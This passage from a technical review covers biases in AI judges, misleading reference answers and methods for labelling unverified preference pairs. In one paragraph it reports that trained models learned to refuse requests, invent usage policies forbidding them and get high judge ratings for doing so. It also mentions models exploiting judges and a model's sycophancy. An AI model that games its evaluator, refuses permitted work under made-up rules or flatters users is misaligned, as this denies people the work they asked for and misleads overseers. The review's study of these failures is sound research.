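| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.0 | 21.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| GLM-4 | 8.8 | 19.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 5.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 2.7 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15 percent of its verdicts after a fake citation was added, but it changed nearly as many when the input was unchanged. A claimed majority had a clear effect on every judge, though the size of the majority made little difference.

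Reasoning before the verdict partly protects a judge from deferring. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false claims of majority support to wrong answers and found that reasoning models often began with an independent assessment, identified the conflict with the majority, and then reasoned towards the majority's view. They were less swayed than ordinary models on factual questions, but not on questions of preference.

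In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran most of Ye and colleagues' tests on seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Every typed decision model was biased in at least three of twelve tests, and several favored answers that a majority was said to prefer or that carried a famous model's name. The typed decision models were more biased than the 2026 language models. Style had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

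Most of the other edits mainly reversed verdicts the typed decision models had been unsure about. The log-odds formula predicts this, because adding a fixed amount for a source changes the verdict only when the content alone leaves the decision close. Well-calibrated models were no less susceptible to the edits.

### Wrong reference answers

A reference answer is an answer key that a judge receives along with the answer it has to grade. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used reference answers to set a judge's own knowledge against a trusted source. Financial analysts marked 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance as right or wrong. The judges then graded these answers with a correct human-written reference, with no reference, or with a version of that reference edited to be wrong.

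The results use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict.

| Reference | Kappa, all questions | Judge could answer the question itself | Judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
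| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The middle column is good evidence of deference. These judges had solved the questions themselves, yet a wrong reference cut their agreement with the analysts from 0.56 to 0.22, mostly because they rejected correct answers. An unrelated reference did not cause a comparable drop. The judges were partly following instructions, since the prompt presented the reference as something to grade against. They occasionally identified the error and disregarded the reference.

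Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite failure, in which judges don't defer when told to. They told judges to grade strictly by the reference answer, then replaced it with a false one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, often because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent.

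The kind of error may explain the difference. Krumdick and colleagues' wrong references kept the style of a worked solution but changed a step. GPT-4o's accuracy, by contrast, fell most with references picked at random from other questions, and fell only to 77.1 percent with plausible false ones. Judges seem to overrule a reference when it clearly contradicts what they know and to defer to it when the error is hard to find.

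Judges also defer less when they can check answers against retrieved facts. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that the reference labels marked wrong but human annotators found correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

### An experiment on default labels

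None of these experiments shows that default labels caused the bias. They tested finished models, most of which were general-purpose models whose full training data is not public. These models could have learned to trust experts and majorities from ordinary text, where both are often right, or from human annotators who also trust them. To establish the cause, researchers would have to vary the labels and train a judge on each version.

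No published study appears to have varied the share of default labels and measured how much the resulting judge defers. Two studies did something similar, but neither used a rule that favours one source. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) varied the share of training pairs with weak and often wrong preferences, and found that a reward model needs a lot of good data to overcome them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared reward models trained on a weaker model's labels with ones trained on correct labels.

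A suitable experiment would use mathematics and programming problems, for which a program can check every answer. A large model and a small one would each answer them, and the researchers would select 20,000 training pairs with exactly one correct answer, 80 percent of them from the large model. The pairs would stay the same while the labels varied:

| Arm | Training labels |
|---|---|
| Fully verified | The program labels every pair |
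| Default | The program labels 75, 50, 20 or 5 percent, and the large model wins the rest |
| Random errors | As many wrong labels as in each default arm, but scattered at random |
| Verified only | The checked pairs from each default arm, without the others |
| Restyled default | The 20 percent default labels, after a third model rewrites all answers in one style |

The main test would use 1,000 held-out verified upsets and another 1,000 pairs that the large model won. The standard error on the upsets would be at most 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the training several times per arm would show how much results vary between runs. A third test set would pair right and wrong answers from the same model, so that recognising the source couldn't help identify the right answer.

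The next table gives the predictions when the program checks 20 percent of pairs. "High" means close to the fully verified judge.

| Hypothesis | Upsets, default | Upsets, random errors | Upsets, restyled default | Same-model pairs, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge learns quality despite the defaults | High | High | High | High |
| It learns quality but predicts the default label | Near 0% | High | High | High |
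| It learns only to recognise the source | Near 0% | High | High | Near 50% |
| Wrong labels do equal harm whatever their pattern | Lower | Equally low | Equally low | Lower |

In the default arms, a judge that always recognises the source and fits the labels exactly should pick the challenger in clear upsets when the program checks 75 percent of pairs, but never when the program checks 20 percent. A gradual decline in these picks as the checking rate falls would suggest that the judge recognises the source only some of the time. Comparing each default arm with its verified-only arm would show whether the default labels help.

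The researchers should then train an answering model against each judge, because a judge's test scores may not predict how well it works in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges, some that reasoned and some that didn't, on labels from a large model, gpt-oss-120b. Both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree. But models trained against the non-reasoning judges soon learned to exploit them, while models trained against the reasoning judges got high ratings from gpt-oss-120b.

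Those high ratings were misleading too. The trained models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and declare the refusal appropriate, and gpt-oss-120b rated these responses highly. The final measure should therefore be the program's check of each answer. If a default-trained judge mainly rewards the large model's style, the answering model will probably adopt that style without becoming more accurate, much as the bug-fixing model did without VARL's verifier.

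## Other ways to handle unverified comparisons

A developer who can't check every pair has several alternatives to declaring the incumbent the winner.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several rules | Rules that can leave a pair unlabelled | A probability for each pair | Finding rules with unrelated errors | Treating one rule as certain |
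| Soft labels and ties | An estimate of how often the default is right | A probability in place of a win | Almost nothing | Overconfidence |
| Random checks | A few hundred verified labels | An error rate and a corrected loss | Annotators' time | Errors that all favour one side |
| Hiding or balancing sources | Rewritten answers, or verified wins for both sources | Pairs in which the source predicts less | Model calls or discarded data | Learning the source |
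| Confidence weights | Verified labels for part of the data | A label and a weight for every other pair | Training a small model | Counting guesses as much as clear cases |
| Label refinement | Demonstrations and comparisons | Better demonstrations | Repeated comparison and retraining | An incumbent that is often wrong |

### Combining several rules

In *Data Programming* (2016), Ratner, De Sa and colleagues proposed that developers write several rules for labelling data. Each rule picks A, picks B or gives no label. A statistical model then estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, without any verified labels. The simplest version assumes that the rules make their mistakes independently and that A and B are equally likely to be better, which shuffling the answers ensures.

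For example, a developer might use these three rules:

- The large model's answer is better.
- The answer without arithmetic mistakes is better. A program applies this rule and abstains when it finds no difference.
- The answer that a small AI judge prefers is better.

If two rules have accuracies a₁ and a₂, then

2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

Suppose the source rule agrees with the program on 74 percent of the pairs they both label and with the AI judge on 62 percent, and the program and the AI judge agree on 66 percent. The left side of the formula is then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.32, respectively. If all three rules do better than chance, the source rule's accuracy a is 80 percent, because (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36. The same calculation gives 90 percent for the program and 70 percent for the AI judge.

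"The large model is right" is now one fallible vote, and the other rules can overrule it.

| Program picks | AI judge picks | Probability that the incumbent is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 80% |
| Nothing | Challenger | 63% |
| Challenger | Nothing | 31% |
| Challenger | Challenger | 16% |
| Incumbent | Incumbent | 99% |

The method in the first row is still a default, though a less confident one. Data programming helps only on pairs that another rule covers, or that are similar enough to those pairs for the trained judge to generalise.

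*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a working system. In two collaborations with US government agencies and on four public datasets, its models came within 3.6 percent, on average, of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets. On five tasks, weighting the rules by estimated accuracy improved the labels by 0.1 to 7 percentage points over a plain majority vote. Experts could write many rules for these tasks, such as finding side effects of drugs in medical papers, but rules for judging an essay are harder to write.

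### Rules that err together

The method can fail badly when rules share their mistakes. *Snorkel* gives an example with ten rules. Five are right 99 percent of the time and err independently. The other five always agree with one another and are right half the time. The simple model assumes that all ten err independently, and under that assumption only perfectly accurate rules would always agree, so it estimates that the five identical rules are 100 percent accurate. The five good rules agree with the identical ones half the time, so it estimates that they are 50 percent accurate.

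This mistake is easy to make with preference data. If the large model writes long answers with many headings, then "the large model is right", "the longer answer is right" and "the answer with more headings is right" are close to one rule counted three times.

AI judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between judges' errors and calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as n real ones:

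effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure independence.

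Snorkel can search for pairs of rules that depend on each other. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, go further and split judges' scores into a part due to quality and parts due to shared influences such as length or style. This lowered error by up to 26.8 percent across 12 benchmarks. But the method normally assumes that the strongest pattern the judges share is quality. If most of the judges learned from the same default, that pattern could be the incumbent's style. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set for finding shared mistakes.

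### Probabilities and ties

A developer who knows that the incumbent wins 80 percent of the time can put that number in the label. If P is the judge's probability that the incumbent's answer is better, the loss for one pair becomes

loss = −[0.8 × log P + 0.2 × log(1 − P)]

The soft label caps the judge's confidence at 80 percent, but it still favours the incumbent by the same amount in every unchecked pair. A judge that uses only the source can reach an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. One that uses only quality can't get below 0.63, even if it always identifies the better answer. With hard labels the figures were 0 and 0.50, so the soft label reduces the advantage of recognising the source but doesn't remove it.

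Mixing in verified labels helps, but the size of the benefit depends on how the other pairs are labelled. The table covers a judge that recognises both source and quality, where the developer has verified a random 20 percent of pairs.

| Label for unchecked pairs | Learned chance that a clearly better challenger wins | Share of pairs to check before the judge picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins | 0.2 | Over 50% |
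| 80% for the incumbent | 0.36 | Over 37.5% |
| Tie | 0.6 | Any |
| None (pair discarded) | 1 | Any |

An accurate soft label can still produce a judge that never picks the challenger. Labelling the pairs as ties is usually inaccurate, but it preserves every verdict because it favours neither source. However, it also pushes the scores close together. Discarding the pairs avoids both problems but leaves a smaller dataset.

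Ideally, a tie means that someone compared the answers and found them equal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues split the label evenly when an annotator called two clips equally good, and left the pair out when the annotator couldn't compare them. Real ties are common enough to matter. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate between two models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, is 11.4 percent, and 21.1 percent when the models are closely matched.

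Experiments on how to treat ties disagree somewhat. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labelling them 0.5 on three simulated puzzles and found small, inconsistent differences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding near-ties to DPO training made models worse at translation and summarisation. They had given each near-tie a winner, however, so this is better evidence against forcing a winner than against ties. The damage disappeared when they used formulas that treat a tie as a third outcome. In one of these, the Rao-Kupper model,

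P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(r(B) − r(A)))

With ν = 3, two equally good answers each win a quarter of the time and tie the other half.

Another approach tries to undo the errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same known chance ε of being reversed. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

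On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. But a default reverses every challenger win and no incumbent win, so the correction's assumption about label errors fails completely. With ε = 0.2, the correction makes the problem worse. The ordinary loss's gradient shrinks as the judge becomes more confident in the incumbent, whereas the size of the corrected loss's gradient never falls below 0.33.

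A model could also estimate a separate probability for each pair. These probabilities can carry information about the content, but *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that such labels may pass on the model's biases.

### Checking a random sample

If a developer checks 200 random pairs and the incumbent wins 160, the estimated win rate is 80 percent. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 5.5 points. The developer should expect the incumbent to lose about 160 of 800 unchecked pairs, and probably between 116 and 204. At one to ten dollars a label, checking the 200 pairs costs $200 to $2,000. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,540 checks.

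The sample can also correct results from the unchecked pairs. The idea behind prediction-powered inference is to compute a result with cheap labels for every pair, measure how far those labels distort it in the random sample, and subtract the distortion. For a judge's loss:

corrected loss = average loss on default labels, over all pairs + average of (loss on verified label − loss on default label), over the checked pairs

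In the usual example of 1,000 pairs with 200 checks and 40 known upsets, the correction reverses the ranking of two judges.

| Judge | Loss on default labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the incumbent 96% in every pair | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Gives the better answer 90% in every pair | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The developer can also train on the corrected loss. The verified and default losses cancel wherever the incumbent won, so only the 40 upsets contribute to the correction. Each one adds five challenger labels and removes five incumbent labels, because it stands for five upsets in the full dataset. Bekker and colleagues derive an almost identical rule for positive-unlabelled data. If a positive case had a chance e of being labelled, it counts as a positive with weight 1/e, and a copy of it counts as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e. Here those weights are 5 and −4. The second is −4 rather than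 −5 because their known positives don't also carry a default label. They prove that the result is correct on average if e is correct.

Negative weights are risky with a flexible model, which can lower its loss by memorising the 40 upsets, much as the robot discriminators memorised their demonstrations. It may be safer to train on the verified pairs and use the corrected loss only to choose between judges.

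Because the default label is the same for every pair, combining it with the checked sample estimates the incumbent's win rate no more precisely than the sample alone. An AI judge's labels can make the estimate more precise. Suppose a judge picks the incumbent in 84 percent of 100,000 pairs. In the 200 checked pairs, it wrongly picks the incumbent 16 times and the challenger 6 times, which overstates the incumbent's win rate by 5 points. The corrected estimate is 79 percent, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the sample alone.

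Developers often want to focus their checks on suspicious pairs, which is fine if they set and record each pair's chance of being checked beforehand. In the earlier example, reviewers checked 60 percent of the 200 visibly flawed pairs and 10 percent of the 800 smooth ones. If 40 percent of the flawed pairs and 15 percent of the smooth ones are upsets, there are 200 upsets in all.

| | Flawed pairs | Smooth pairs | Total |
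|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Upsets found | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Upsets found, divided by the chance of a check | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The raw count gives an upset rate of 30 percent, while the weighted count, which uses inverse-probability weighting, gives the correct 20 percent. If the developer hadn't recorded the chances of a check and had guessed 5 percent for the smooth pairs, the estimate would be 32 percent, which is further from the truth than the raw count. Every pair also needs a reasonable chance of being checked, because very small chances make the estimate unstable. In this example, finding one more upset among the smooth pairs would raise the estimate by one percentage point.

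### Hiding and balancing sources

Developers can also make the source harder to recognise. They can delete names, strip headings and bullet points, match answers by length, or have another model rewrite both answers in one style. The selection of facts, typical mistakes and the structure of an argument are harder to disguise. Quality also remains a clue to the source, but developers would not want to remove differences in quality.

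To check whether the rewritten answers still reveal their source, a developer can train a classifier to guess it. The developer should also look at the classifier's confidence on individual pairs, because average accuracy can hide a problem. A classifier that is certain about a tenth of the pairs and guesses on the rest is right only 55 percent of the time. But if a fifth of the pairs are checked, a judge that picks up the same cues will defer whenever it is more than 62.5 percent sure of the source, including on that tenth. Testing the classifier on pairs in which a program found both answers correct, or both wrong, helps separate stylistic cues from real differences in quality.

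Balancing leaves the cues in place but makes them useless for predicting the label. With 160 verified wins for the incumbent and 40 for the challenger, the developer can give each challenger win four times the weight. A judge that always picks the incumbent then matches half the total weight, no better than chance. Weighting reduces precision, because the 200 weighted pairs carry about as much information as 128 equally weighted ones. The labels also have to be balanced within each topic. If the large model wins every mathematics pair and loses every poetry pair, a judge can still predict the label from source and topic together.

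Balancing requires verified wins for both sides, which default labels can't provide. An alternative is to take the winner and the loser from the same source, as Fanconi and colleagues did when they inserted errors into expert solutions. This works only if the inserted errors resemble those in the answers the judge will later evaluate.

### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a small model to label most of the data. They trained a model with 125 or 500 million parameters on human comparisons, had it label the remaining pairs, and trained a larger model on those labels. If the small model gives its preferred answer a probability P, the pair gets the weight

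weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

Weighting pairs by confidence makes a pair at 55 percent count a tenth as much as a certain one, and a pair at 90 percent count eight tenths as much. Unlike a confidence threshold, this weighting discards no pairs. A small weight slows the growth of the gap between the two scores but doesn't limit how large it gets, as a soft label would.

A separate reward model scored the model's answers from before and after preference training, and the win rate was how often the later answer scored higher. With human labels for 20 percent of the data, the method reached a win rate of 70.3 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for training on all the human labels. With human labels for 30 percent, it beat training on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 12.3 points, and lost the eighth by 2.0 points.

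These results are surprising, since the small models agreed with the human labels on only 63 to 69 percent of pairs. But there are reasons for caution, as each figure comes from a single run and the reward model that did the scoring may share the small models' preferences. More importantly, the larger models differed before preference training began. Each had first learned to imitate the chosen answers, which the small model had picked in one case and humans in the other, so a method could score well partly because it began from a worse model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* raises the further question of whether judges trained on a weaker model's labels learn general preferences or only the patterns of one dataset.

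This method can replace a default only if the small model is trained on verified labels. If it were trained on the default label "the incumbent wins", it would be most confident on the pairs whose source is easiest to recognise, and the weights would emphasise those pairs.

### Repairing the demonstrations

Comparisons can also be used to test the incumbent itself. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied demonstrations that are often wrong. Each round of their method has four steps:

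1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it memorised.
3. Have an annotator compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15 percent of the dataset, and train a new model from scratch on the result.

They simulated poor supervision by having small models write the demonstrations and make the comparisons. In all four settings, covering mathematics, database code and safe answers to instructions, refinement improved the model more than DPO did, and DPO often brought no gain. They argue that DPO does worse because small changes to the model can't correct what it learned from bad demonstrations, while large changes let it exploit errors in the comparisons.

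A study with people gave similar results, with refinement again beating DPO over two rounds. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and others made 1,000 quick comparisons per round for each method. One worker who was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest, and another worker chose the model's correct explanation over that one.

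The comparisons are essential. Performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without using them. An annotator that always sided with the demonstrator would also be useless, because no demonstration would ever change.

Ye and colleagues write that the data improves as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time, but this holds only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones on average. If a new answer corrects a mistake in 5 percent of cases and introduces one in 15 percent, the annotator has to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

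### When a plain default is enough

Other methods are unlikely to improve much on a default label when the developer has confirmed that the incumbent is almost always better. If 300 random checks find no pair where the incumbent is worse, the rate of such pairs is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even a judge that always picked the incumbent would then make very few mistakes on similar pairs. RARO's Countdown data, where the expert was always right, was close to this.

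It can also be enough when the goal is a better answering model and nobody will reuse the judge, as with Geng and colleagues' size rule. The developer should then accept that the model may pick up the incumbent's habits along with its skills. Testing both sources beforehand for habits such as giving in to a user's objections would have revealed Olmo 3's sycophancy.

When the challenger is the model being trained, a default label is reasonable at the start, while that model is plainly worse, but becomes less reasonable as the model improves. The Atari agents surpassed their demonstrator after later comparisons had outnumbered the automatic labels. A developer can repeat the random checks during training and drop the default once the challenger begins to win regularly.
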